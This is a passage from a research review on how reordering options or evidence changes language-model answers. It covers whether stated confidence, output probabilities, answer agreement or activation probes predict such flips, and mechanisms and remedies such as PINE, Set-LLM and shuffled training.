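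That result covers only the wordings that led to equivalent answers, so it can't show what happens to confidence when a rewording changes the answer. In a second test that comes closer to this case, Xia and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and drew ten answers at random, so some differed in meaning by chance. The gap in confidence between answers with different meanings was at most 3 to 7 points larger than the gap between equivalent answers. On the general facts, this steady confidence came with an average calibration error of 61 points.

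Both experiments suggest that a model's stated confidence depends mostly on the question, or on the model's habits, and very little on the answer it accompanies. It may therefore be of little help in choosing between two conflicting recommendations. If a model recommends one flat with 88% confidence and, after the options are shuffled, another with 85%, the 3-point difference is smaller than the variation between repeated replies.

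### Training a model to state lower numbers

Xi and colleagues attribute overconfidence in reasoning models partly to training that usually rewards only correct answers. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. They added a reward for accurate confidence on factual questions, but over 437 training steps, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They had tuned this method only lightly, so better versions might work.

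The researchers had more success training the model on rewritten versions of its own answers. The model first answers each training question 20 times, with the options in a new random order each time. A probe, a small classifier applied to the network's internal activations just before the answer, then estimates the chance that each answer is right. The researchers replace the confidence stated in the model's text, both in the reasoning and at the end, with this estimate.

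In a version of the method for factual questions, for example, the model had named York, at 85% confidence, as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, when the right answer was Glasgow. The probe's estimate was 66%, so the rewritten text changed only the number, to 66%. A second model filters out texts whose tone no longer fits the number, such as one with "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. The researchers then fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-14B on the remaining texts, and the trained model states its confidence without the probe.

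For comparison, they trained another copy using a simpler target, the share of the 20 answers that were right. The table shows average stated confidence, with accuracy in brackets. Each model's questions are grouped by its own answers:

| Most common answer | Trained on the probe's estimates | Trained on the share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all four orders | 91% (98%) | 92% (98%) |
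| Changes with the order | 62% (45%) | 51% (44%) |
| The same wrong answer in all four orders | 69% (6%) | 65% (7%) |

Training on the probe's estimates made the model's confidence a much better warning that an answer depends on order. The gap in confidence between questions the model reliably gets right and questions where order changes the answer grew from 9 points to 29. On the order-dependent questions, confidence exceeded accuracy by 43 points before training and 17 after. The model's overall calibration error fell from 8.5 points to 2.3, and from 12.7 to 5.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test not used in training.

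The simpler target gave a better average result on order-dependent questions, where the confidence of the model trained on it came within 7 points of accuracy. But a user sees a single stated confidence rather than the average, and this model's confidence varied widely when it answered the same prompt repeatedly. The standard deviation was 20 points, compared with 9 for the model trained on the probe's estimates. Its overall calibration error was 10.9 points, worse than before any training.

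Xi and colleagues describe the confidence of their probe-trained model as less sensitive to option order. They are comparing it with the model trained on the share of right answers, whose confidence varied by 7.2 points between orders. The probe-trained model's confidence varied by 3.6 points, twice the 1.8 points of the original Qwen3-14B. The original varied less only because its stated confidence was nearly the same for every question.

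A variant of the method comes close to the ideal of a number that is equally low in every order. It uses the average of the probe's 20 estimates as the target for all 20 answers to a question. Because each answer came from a different random order, this teaches the model to state a figure that doesn't depend on the order. The variant performed almost identically to the original method, averaging 62% on order-dependent questions.

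That result fits what the probe can detect. On factual questions, it was good at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but much weaker at identifying the right answer among several to the same question. The training therefore improves tracking across questions, but gives little help to a user who gets different answers from two orders and wants to know which to believe.

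### Wrong in every order

When the trained model gave the same wrong answer in all four orders, it stated 69% confidence, although only 6% of those answers were right. That was higher than its confidence on questions where order changed the answer. Training with the probe could not have corrected this overconfidence, because the probe's own estimates were too high, averaging 71% on training questions that Qwen3-14B never answered correctly.

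Shuffling the options can't expose these errors either, so a reply that stays the same in several orders, with high confidence each time, may still be wrong.

To train the probe, researchers also have to know which answers are right. MMLU comes with an answer key, but a question such as which of two jobs to accept usually doesn't. Xi and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice experiment on one other model, Ministral-3-8B, and found the same pattern. Both models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

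### Flip rates and stated doubt

FACET-PROBE provides some evidence on commercial models. Paruchuri and colleagues gave seven models hard medical questions in four-turn conversations. In each of the first three turns, the model received one piece of evidence and stated its confidence from 0 to 1. In the fourth, it gave a final answer.

The researchers subtracted each model's stated doubt, taken from the third confidence figure, from its flip rate. The gaps ranged from 8.8 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.1 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. More capable models tended to have smaller gaps, although seven models are too few to establish a trend.

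Paruchuri and colleagues conclude that stated confidence understates the risk from reordering. But a model whose stated confidence matched its accuracy would also show a gap, as the opening section explained. For example, if a model always states 90% confidence and has an independent 90% chance of giving its usual, correct answer in each order, the gap is about 37 points.

The same calculation for other levels of confidence shows how much of the reported range honest models could produce:

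| Honest stated confidence | Flip rate over six orders | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 11% | 9 points |
| 90% | 47% | 37 points |
| 70% | 88% | 58 points |
| 50% | 97% | 47 points |

The gap peaks at about 58 points and then shrinks as confidence falls further, so a model that is right 70% of the time and states its confidence accurately looks worse than one that does the same but is right half the time. Only ChatGPT 5.4-mini's gap is above the peak, by 4 points, which is less than the margins of error of 8 to 15 points for flip rates in parts of the audit.

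The gap also depends on whether errors under different orders are independent. Suppose that for each question, exactly one of the six orders leads the model to a wrong answer. A model with accurate confidence would state 83%, flip on every question and have a gap of 83 points. A gap therefore cannot prove overconfidence, whatever its size, without information about how the flips are distributed.

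ChatGPT 5.4-mini may be badly overconfident on medical questions, but the gap can't show whether it is. A single figure per model, averaged over all its questions, also can't show whether the model is less confident on the questions where its answer flips.

Their allowance for chance is also rough. They use the share of three-turn conversations in which the model's answer changed, and some of those changes may have been reasonable responses to new evidence.

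### Similar probabilities, different diagnoses

Stated confidence might stay high because models misreport what they compute. If so, the probabilities behind the text could give a warning that the text leaves out. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. Its prompt told the models not to state any confidence, so its confidence figures are computed from the output probabilities of ten candidate diagnoses.

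Feng and colleagues gave nine open-weight models facts from published case reports, one at a time. After each fact, the model either waited for more or committed to a diagnosis, which ended the case. Three other models had marked the point in each case where the facts first singled out the right diagnosis, on average the 21st fact of about 26. The researchers shuffled the facts before that point and left the rest in place.

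Shuffling the facts changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Much of that isn't strictly an order effect, because a model that commits after five facts has seen a different five in each order. A fairer comparison uses only the cases in which the model was still waiting at the marked point in both orders, and so had seen the same facts. In those cases, the outcome differed 6% to 21% of the time for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Qwen3-8B, usually committed so early that only seven cases qualified.

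At the marked point, the two orders had produced similar probabilities. Feng and colleagues measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap at all. The average divergences ranged from 0.009 to 0.044. The researchers conclude that order changes how models use information even when it barely changes their beliefs.

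Those averages are compatible with larger changes in probability than they suggest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an average divergence of 0.015 and different outcomes in 21% of cases. With two candidates, a favourite that drops from 82.5% to 67.5% produces a divergence of 0.015. The average would also be nearly the same if 98% of comparisons matched exactly and the other 2% reversed completely. It therefore can't show that probabilities were similar in the cases where the diagnosis changed.

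Chance could explain much of the disagreement in the fairer comparison. In a related test, Feng and colleagues reassigned the letters A to J among the diagnoses without changing the facts or the order of the list, and 10% to 29% of outcomes changed. Some of those changes come from sensitivity to letters and some from ordinary variation between runs. The 6% to 21% for reordered facts is no larger, though the two ranges aren't strictly comparable because the letter test included cases where models committed early. Repeated runs of a single order would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

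The two orders also count as disagreeing when the model names a disease in one and never commits to a diagnosis in the other. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two Kimi models had the highest disagreement rates in the fairer comparison, and they failed to commit in roughly a third of all cases. For these models, order may often have determined whether the patient got an answer. A confidence figure for the diagnosis wouldn't show this, because the model can favour the same disease in both orders but submit it in only one.

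### What the model has already written

When a model states its confidence after answering, it is continuing text that already includes the answer. If it narrowly preferred an option because that option came first, the text contains the choice, and perhaps some arguments for it, but does not show how close the comparison was. A high confidence number is therefore consistent with the text.

Feng and colleagues found that this pull on computed confidence can be strong. They measured the probabilities that models assigned to the ten diagnoses with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, each of six Qwen models gave its top diagnosis a probability at least 99 percentage points higher than the runner-up's on average, yet only 11% to 38% of the diagnoses they submitted were right. For Qwen3.8-27B, calibration error rose from 31 points without reasoning to 74 with it.

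Once a model has reasoned its way to a diagnosis, the letter that follows is almost certain because it only has to repeat that conclusion. This certainty reflects how predictable the next word is and is little evidence about the patient. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less certain, with an average lead of 36 points. Reasoning also led the models to commit before they had enough facts in at least 94% of cases, which accounts for part of the rise in error.

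Stated numbers also tend to agree with what came before them. On factual questions, 23% of Qwen3-14B's replies included a confidence level in the reasoning. Xi and colleagues found that the final number differed from that earlier level by more than 20 points in only 0.5% of those replies. Both numbers could reflect the same underlying estimate, so agreement alone doesn't prove that the model copied the first. But when they trained a copy of the model with ConfTuner, a method that adjusts only the final number, the share with a gap that large rose to 28%. In one typical reply, the reasoning gave a confidence of around 60%, and the final number was 20.

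In FACET-PROBE's conversations, a model giving its third confidence figure could see the two it had given on less evidence. If the model kept the third figure close to those two, the figure would have an order effect of its own, because it would partly reflect whichever evidence arrived first. An opinion given early serves as a similar anchor in the belief-adjustment model.

To measure the influence directly, a researcher could have a model rate the same answer twice, once with its earlier reply visible and once in a new conversation without it. If the first rating were higher, the difference would come from seeing the reply. Neither the reasoning test nor the ConfTuner comparison isolates this effect, because both changed other things besides whether an answer was visible.

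### A change of wording that does move confidence

An irrelevant change to a prompt can alter the confidence a model states. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests gain-loss framing, in which the same odds appear as a chance of success or a chance of failure. For example, a user might tell the model that a treatment has a 60% chance of a favourable outcome, or a 40% chance of not achieving it. The study covers 240 decisions in health, finance, careers and consumer law, with the chance of success set at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%.

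Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered yes, no or uncertain and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The framing changed the answer in 32.4% of comparisons. In a smaller test with three of the models, answers differed substantially more between the two framings than between repeated runs of the same framing, so chance isn't the main explanation.

Confidence differed between the two framings by an average of 0.70 points on the 1-to-5 scale, or 18% of its range. That figure counts differences in either direction, so random variation can inflate it. But confidence was also 0.35 points higher, on average, when the models read about the chance of failure, and random variation wouldn't consistently raise confidence under one framing.

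The answer format may explain why confidence moved here but stayed flat under shuffled options. Only 0.63% of comparisons switched between "yes" and "no". Nearly all the other changes were between "uncertain" and a definite answer, most often from "uncertain" when the prompt mentioned success to "no" when it mentioned failure. It makes sense for a "no" to come with a higher confidence number than an "uncertain". Xi and colleagues cite Kumaran's finding that stated confidence is a far better predictor of whether a model will submit an answer or abstain than of whether the answer is right, which fits this explanation.

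Multiple-choice questions offer no middle option such as "uncertain", so a model must either change its answer or keep it. A third answer turns many reversals into smaller changes, as it does when judge models may declare a tie. A test of option order that allowed "uncertain" might find fewer reversals and more change in confidence than Xi and colleagues did.

Numerical confidence ratings changed more clearly than the confidence expressed in words. Three people read 140 pairs of replies without knowing which framing had produced them. They judged the replies to the failure framing as more directive and as presenting more risk, but their judgments of how certain the replies sounded did not differ significantly. Someone who read only the explanation and ignored the rating would see little sign that the model's confidence had changed.

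Stated confidence shifted more within a question here than it did when options were shuffled, but the shift gives the user no usable warning. A person who mentions the chance of failure gets firmer advice and a higher confidence rating, although the odds are the same. An average shift between framings also can't show whether confidence was lower on the decisions where framing changed the advice.

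## Confidence computed from probabilities, repeated answers and activations

Some signals other than a model's stated confidence help predict whether its answer will flip when the order changes. Researchers have tested three: the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, the agreement among its repeated answers, and the activations inside the network. Such a signal is useful only if it can be computed from a single order.

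### Output probabilities in decision models

Output probabilities are easiest to study in decision models, because these models return one for every listed option. Laya, an open-weight decision model, gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Its confidence is the highest of those probabilities.

This number might predict flips, but a confidence threshold works only if the position bias is small. Suppose a model prefers option A to option B by *d* decibans on merit, and being listed first adds *b* decibans. The odds for A are then *d* + *b* when A comes first and *d* − *b* when it comes second. The answer flips only if *d* is smaller than *b*, which means the confidence in either order is below 2*b*. A confidence of 90% is about 9.5 decibans, so if being listed first adds no more than 4.7 decibans, no answer above 90% can flip. But if it adds 20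 decibans, a model with no preference between the options will choose whichever comes first with 99% confidence.

Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, asked Laya 951 questions in three to six orders each. The answer changed on 25.8% of them. They sorted the questions into thirds by confidence and found that the answer changed on 54% of questions in the least confident third, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third. The least confident third contained 70% of all the questions whose answers changed. Among the most confident fifth, 2.6% still changed.

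Those figures probably overstate how much a user would learn from one reply, because Khan and L averaged the confidence over all the orders. If a model is 90% confident in one order and 40% in another, its average is 65%, but a user shown only the first order would see 90%. Language may also explain part of the pattern. More than a third of the questions were in languages such as Tamil and Bengali, where this English-trained model often scored close to chance. On the English questions alone, the flip rate was 19.7%.

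Other decision models also report lower confidence on items where reordering changes their answer. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) swapped the order of options or sentences in tests of social bias. Eight of the systems they tested reported a confidence. At least one answer flipped in 82 model-dataset pairs, and average confidence was lower on the flipped items in 79 of them. The median gap was 19 percentage points. Jev, a commercial decision model, switched between "can't be determined" and "the physician" on one item, with confidence of 43% in one order and 34% in the other. On another item it chose the physician in both orders, with confidence of 94% and 92%.

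Mozo Quesada and colleagues also reran seven of these systems with the order of the options unchanged. None of the 454,372 decisions with a confidence of at least 70% changed. So if one of these systems changes a confident answer when the options are reordered, chance is unlikely to be the cause.

In 20 of 22 comparisons, confident answers from two related models, Clef and Clef-flash, leaned further towards social stereotypes than unconfident ones. A company that sent only the uncertain decisions to a person would catch many of the unstable answers but miss the most biased ones.

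Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model will give the same verdict when the order of the answers changes. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had eight decision models choose the better of two answers. On one set of questions, Perplexity Decider and Tev1 had similar calibration errors, of 7 and 9 points. Beyond the changes expected by chance, swapping the answers changed 8% of Perplexity Decider's verdicts and 24% of Tev1's.

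Across the eight models, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 60% flipped, compared with 3% of those above 90%. These figures combine the effect of order with that of other irrelevant cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer. They leave out two kinds of cue that overturned even confident verdicts: a fake citation attached to the better answer and an emotional tone.

### Judges that flip while confident

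*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test because it takes the confidence from one order only. Jev and 15 other judges compared 1,850 pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the answers changed 46% of Jev's verdicts when its confidence was below 60%, but only 3 of 1,293 verdicts when its confidence was at least 90%.

The chat models in this test had to write a probability for each answer alongside their verdict. Those numbers are stated confidence, whereas Jev's come directly from its output. The published counts give the flip rates on either side of a 90% threshold:

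| Judge | Share of verdicts at 90% or above | Flip rate at 90% or above | Flip rate below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 70% | 0.2% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87% | 0% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 2% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 6% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90% | 8% | 29% |

For Jev, 92 of the 95 flips fell below the threshold, so repeating only the 30% of comparisons below it, with the answers swapped, would find nearly all the flips. The same policy would miss 131 of Qwen3.5's 187 flips. Qwen3.5's confident verdicts flip less often than its others, but it gives so many of them that they account for most of its flips.

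GPT-6 Astra did as well as Jev, with all 23 of its flips below 90%. So a chat model's written numbers can track order effects across questions, even though Qwen3-14B's barely did in the earlier experiments. GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger model, and it had to give a probability for each answer instead of one confidence rating for its choice. Either difference could explain the better result, and the study doesn't separate them.

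Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders shows how much information the first order lacked. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5, the averaged confidence distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones much better than confidence from a single order did. For Jev it was no better, which suggests that Jev's confidence in one order already reflected most of the doubt that the second order would reveal.

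Jev also chose among four answers to each of 100 prompts, with every answer appearing once in each position. Its choice changed with the order on 13 prompts, and its average confidence was below 56% on each of them. On a harder set of 4,500 pairs, its choice flipped 381 times, but only 16 of those flips came at 90% confidence or more.

Decision models write no text, while a chat assistant often reasons before it answers. Feng and colleagues' medical cases showed that reasoning can push output probabilities close to 100% even when the answer is wrong. Kang's small chat model was also nearly certain of answers that reversed with the order of the questions. The results for decision models are therefore weak evidence that a chat assistant's output probabilities would give the same warning.

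### Why agreement under one order is not enough

Another way to compute confidence is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the replies, and count how often the most common answer appears. If 45 of 50 replies recommend the same phone, the agreement is 90%.

Suppose a user asks which of two phones to buy, and the model always recommends the one listed first. Over 50 runs in each order, it recommends phone A every time A is first and phone B every time B is first, so its answers agree perfectly within each order. A model that strongly preferred phone A on its merits would also recommend A in all 50 runs with A first. More runs in that order can't distinguish the two models, because they give different answers only when B is first.

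If each of the 50 runs had used a random order, about 25 would have recommended each phone, and agreement would have fallen to about 50%. Randomizing the order takes no more computation than doing all 50 runs in a single order, but separating order effects from chance still requires a control in which the order stays the same.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B behaves almost exactly like this. They showed it pairs of sentences and asked whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2. It said yes to nearly all 1,508 pairs in both orders. It was therefore right almost every time the more stereotypical sentence came first, and 0.5% of the time when it came second.

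Other judges show the same gap between repeatability and stability described earlier for Qwen 3 8B. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight decision models. Six gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time when given an identical request again, but swapping the answers influenced all eight. *Will the Judge Flip?* tested four small judges on 100 comparisons. Repeating the comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 per judge. Those judges ran without randomness, which makes near-perfect agreement between repeats automatic and therefore uninformative.

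Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model's most common answer stays the same when the answer options are reordered. The test used 48 four-option questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. The most common answer had the same content across orders on only 56% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1 mini.

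Both models looked much steadier within a single order, with average agreement of 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-4.1 mini in a separate run on 48 GPQA questions. Some of the changes under shuffling could be due to chance, since a narrow majority can switch between two sets of 50 replies, and the shuffling test didn't repeat the original order to measure this. The models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whichever answer it held, compared with the 25% expected without a preference.

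Low agreement among repeated answers is more informative than high agreement. If a model gives mixed answers with the options in one order, the choice is probably close, and answers to close choices change more often when the options are reordered. High agreement can mean either that the model consistently picks the same option in any order or that it consistently picks whichever option is in a particular position.

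High agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is right. In Ding's main study, which covered many more GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of its replies agreed. On 50 questions, agreement predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence did, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. Ding did not test whether either signal predicted flips.

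### Predicting a flip from activations

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text. *Will the Judge Flip?* tests whether they can be used to predict a flip before the judge gives its verdict. Each judge read two answers, wrote brief reasoning and a confidence from 0 to 100, and then gave a verdict. The researchers trained a probe on the activations recorded just before the verdict. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into the probability of a flip.

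To train the probe, the researchers ran comparisons in both orders and labelled each one as flipped or stable. These labels require no answer key, unlike those for the probe that Xi and colleagues used to estimate whether an answer was right, so the method could work for advice where no option is provably best. Once trained, the probe needs each comparison in only one order.

The researchers tested it on questions left out of training and measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen comparison that flipped gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. As a baseline, they trained a predictor on simpler features: stated confidence, the gap between the judge's output scores for the two answers, the difference in the answers' lengths, and which answer the judge chose.

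| Judge | Flip rate | AUROC, probe | AUROC, simpler features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The probe added between 0.06 and 0.11. It worked best for Qwen3-8B and was only moderately better than guessing for Llama-3.1-8B and the smallest Qwen3 model.

The judge's choice is one of the simpler features, and it can predict by itself whether a verdict will flip when the answers are swapped. If a judge favours the first slot, a verdict for the first answer may be due to its position, but a verdict for the second goes against the bias and would probably stay the same after a swap. In the *BayesJudge* test, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second slot, so whenever it chose the first summary, it was almost certain to choose the same summary after a swap.

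To check that the probe wasn't just detecting which answer the judge was about to choose, the researchers also compared flipped and stable pairs in which the judge had made the same choice. The probe's advantage over the simpler features grew slightly, to between 0.11 and 0.13. The probe also transferred to MT-Bench without retraining, scoring between 0.69 and 0.85 on 1,802 comparisons.

### Comparing the signals

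Most of these signals can be compared using AUROC. For the judges that Li and colleagues tested, the published counts allow a rough estimate based only on whether confidence was above or below 90%. The full range of scores would probably distinguish flips from stable judgments better.

| Signal | AUROC for flips | Model calls per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability, Jev | 0.85 | 1 | Output probabilities |
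| Probabilities written by the four chat models above | 0.61 to 0.94 | 1 | The reply |
| Agreement in one order | Not measured | Many (50 in Ding's test) | The replies |
| Activation probe, four small judges | 0.62 to 0.85 | 1, plus training | Activations |

The rows shouldn't be read as a ranking, because they come from different models and different comparisons. For example, most of Jev's pairs were easy, and easy pairs are simple to identify as stable. The fairest comparison is within the probe study, where every signal came from the same judges and the same pairs. In that study, the gap between output scores, used alone, had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.74, and the probe did better for all four judges.

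Measuring agreement among repeated answers in one order is the least efficient check, because it takes many calls and can miss a position bias completely. Swapping two options takes one extra call and shows directly whether the answer changes. One extra order is less reliable with longer lists. Khan and L found that two random orders exposed 77% of Laya's unstable answers on questions with three options, but only 48% on questions with 12. Four orders exposed 82% of the unstable answers on the 12-option questions.

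Predicting flips saves money only when a second call is expensive. Jev costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, so using it to run every comparison in both orders costs less than 1% as much as running them in one order with GPT-6 Astra. Repeating a long answer from a large reasoning model costs much more. *Will the Judge Flip?* doesn't test how many repeat judgments a probe would save or how much time it would add.

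Access is the main obstacle to using activations. Outside researchers can record them only in open-weight models, so only the developer of a closed model could build a warning based on them. Users of an ordinary chatbot usually see neither activations nor output probabilities, so they have to rely on the model's stated confidence or ask again with the same information in a different order.

The probe results suggest that a model can contain information about instability that does not appear in its reply. Adding stated confidence and answer length to the gap between output scores changed the AUROC by between −0.05 and +0.02, so stated confidence contributed almost nothing. Activations from the same moment indicated instability more clearly. However, asking for the confidence before the verdict may have made it less informative, and GPT-6 Astra's written probabilities show that replies sometimes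 contain this information.

A successful probe doesn't show that the judge uses this information or represents its own instability. The activations also reflect the topic and difficulty of a question, and the probe may only be detecting that the two answers are close in quality. The simpler features include the lengths of the answers but not their content. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the text of the questions and answers would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from that text rather than from the judge.

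## Why models depend on order and what reduces it

Reordering a list can change a model's answer because it changes the numbers the network computes from the same words. Two parts of the standard network design cause this, and training adds preferences for certain positions and labels. Remedies range from redesigning the network to asking the same question several times.

### How order enters the computation

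A transformer splits text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Attention updates each token's list with a weighted average of information from other tokens.

Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If a prompt describes phone A, then phone B, and then asks which to buy, the model processes the description of A without any information about B, but processes B with A available. Listing B first reverses this. The last token, which the model uses to predict the first word of its reply, draws on both descriptions, but their internal representations depend on which came first.

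The second source is position encoding, which gives the network each token's position. The most common kind, rotary position embedding, makes the attention between two tokens depend partly on the distance between them, so moving phone A further from the question can change how much it influences the reply.

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that, apart from the causal mask and rotary position embedding, the operations in a transformer treat a token the same way wherever it appears. The researchers gave 20 documents to Llama 3 8B, one of which contained the answer to a question, and compared normal runs with runs in which the documents couldn't use information from each other. The mask generally favoured documents far from the question, near the start of the prompt, while rotary embedding favoured documents close to it.

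*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) explains why the mask favours early text. Later tokens absorb information from earlier ones, so a layer that draws on a later token also draws indirectly on the earlier ones. This effect builds up with every layer.

A network with three tokens shows the effect. Suppose each token gives equal weight to every token it is allowed to draw on. The table shows how much each one contributes to the last token's final state:

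| Network | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the old state | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The last row adds residual connections, which carry each token's old state forward alongside the update. They preserve recent tokens, so the start and end both have more influence than the middle.

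*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation but estimates how much each layer keeps from real models. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a calculation without residual connections.

This theory predicts how much each part of a prompt influences a model, not which option the model will choose. A fixed bias towards the start or end can't explain why the paint-colour models favoured the first of two good options but the second of two poor ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests of judge models, larger models tended to favour the first answer and smaller ones the second, although both share the same basic design.

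### Habits learned in training

Khan and L tested the decision model Laya for learned position preferences by giving it 12 options with identical descriptions and randomly assigned letters. A model with no preference would give each position a probability of 8.3%. Laya gave the most favoured position 18% and the least favoured 4%. Laya's training software keeps options in their listed order unless the developer turns shuffling on, and according to its documentation, this can lead the model to learn a preference for certain positions.

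Laya also preferred some letters to others. When Khan and L retrained it with a layout that makes every option's position equivalent, its preference for certain positions almost disappeared, but a preference for certain letters remained.

These influences are hard to spot in a written answer. Paruchuri and colleagues used a judge model to classify 126 cases in which reordering had changed an answer. It labelled 58% as content rationalisation, meaning that the replies justified different answers with arguments about the options or evidence. The percentage is rough, because the judge was given only short excerpts and three judge models agreed only moderately on a larger set. Still, a sensible explanation is weak evidence that order played no part.

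### A task that some transformers cannot do

A model could ignore order by sorting every list into a standard order, such as alphabetical, before answering. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, study an easier version of this sorting step. The network receives a shuffled list and a description of how it was shuffled, and has to restore the original order. They prove that a simplified transformer with a causal mask can't do this, however many layers it has.

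Suppose the shuffled list is C, A, B. To restore the order A, B, C, the network has to move A from the second position to the first, but the mask prevents the first position from drawing on the second. Adding layers doesn't help, because the same mask applies in all of them. Every shuffle creates this problem, since undoing it means moving at least one item to an earlier position.

Removing the mask or adding blank "scratch" tokens after the list gets around the limit, and two layers are then enough. In a small trained model, Alur and colleagues saw accuracy rise from chance to nearly perfect when they removed the mask. Scratch tokens work because they give the network room to build the sorted version after it has processed every item. Alur and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may help models partly by providing this kind of room, regardless of the text's content.

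The proof covers networks that use only attention layers and represent the list in a particular way. It also concerns what a network can compute, not what it learns. It therefore doesn't show that chatbots must depend on order, or that a chatbot with plenty of scratch space will learn to ignore it.

### Models built to ignore order

Wang and colleagues' method, PINE, removes the influence of order without retraining the model. A developer marks the segments whose order should be irrelevant, such as documents or candidate answers. PINE lets every segment draw on all the others, but within a segment, each word still draws only on the words before it. With position encoding switched off, it then measures how relevant the segments are to each other and gives more relevant segments closer positions. Because these relevance scores don't depend on the original order, reordering the segments doesn't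 change the answer.

PINE also often improved accuracy. On a set of reasoning comparisons, Llama 3 70B picked the better answer 87.6% of the time with PINE, versus 78.9% when the answers were in random order. Gains on the full set of comparisons were smaller, mostly 1 to 5 points, and one model lost a point. In question answering, the 70B model gained 1.2 points with 10 documents but lost 2.0 with 20. PINE took about twice as long as a normal run when judging answers and eight times as long when answering questions with 20 documents. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

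*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes the network and then fine-tunes it. It removes the causal mask from the prompt and numbers the words of every option from the same starting point. If the question takes up positions 0 to 5, each option begins at position 6. It also stops options from attending to each other. Otherwise, the network couldn't distinguish "Paris is great, London is awful" from "Paris is awful, London is great", because each word would have the same position in both.

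On a set of school science questions, an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B answered 55.2% correctly when the answer options were in random order, but only 23.7% correctly in every order. The Set-LLM version scored 57.8% on both measures, or 65.0% with extra training beforehand. Across five base models and four question sets, Set-LLM with the extra training beat a majority vote over many orders in 16 of 20 comparisons, using one run instead of up to 24.

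Egressy and Stühmer tested only multiple-choice questions and models with up to 8 billion parameters. Even a network whose output mathematically doesn't depend on order can give different results on a real computer, because reordering changes the sequence of additions and therefore the rounding errors. Egressy and Stühmer avoided this by running the tests at higher numerical precision, which is slower.

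PINE and Set-LLM both require access to the network's internals, so users of a closed commercial model can't add them. Both also require someone to specify which parts of the prompt form an unordered set. A user who describes three flats in a paragraph hasn't marked them as separate items, and may have listed them in order of preference.

### Training on shuffled options

A developer can also shuffle the options during training, without changing the network's design. Khan and L fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 examples, presenting the options in a new random order each time. The flip rate fell from 25.8% to 7.2%, and average accuracy rose from 69.1% to 86.3%.

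Training on the same examples in their original order cut the flip rate to 11.4%, so most of the drop didn't come from shuffling. Over repeated training runs, the flip rate averaged 8.5% with shuffling (four runs) and 11.3% without it (three runs), but one unshuffled run did better than two shuffled ones, which makes the benefit of shuffling even less certain. Learning the task seems to have mattered more, probably because a model that can tell the options apart relies less on their positions.

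Shuffling also left some of the underlying preference for certain positions. With 12 identical options, the most favoured position received 2.2 times the probability of the least favoured, compared with 4.9 times before training. Retraining with the layout that makes positions equivalent reduced this ratio to 1.2 and the flip rate to 0.5%, with almost the same accuracy (86.0%). Another language model wrote both the training and the test questions, so the gains may be smaller on questions from real users.

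Training a model to give accurate probabilities is not a substitute, since the Ibis0 models still showed order effects after it.

### Asking in several orders

Anyone who can send a question more than once can try the remaining remedies without changing the model. Paruchuri and colleagues compared several in 26 combinations of Gemini model, material and question set:

| Method | Calls | Share answered | Accuracy on questions answered |
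|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 100% | 62.9% |
| Two orders, no answer if they disagree | 2 | 79.7% | 64.8% |
| Majority vote over three orders | 3 | 100% | 64.8% |
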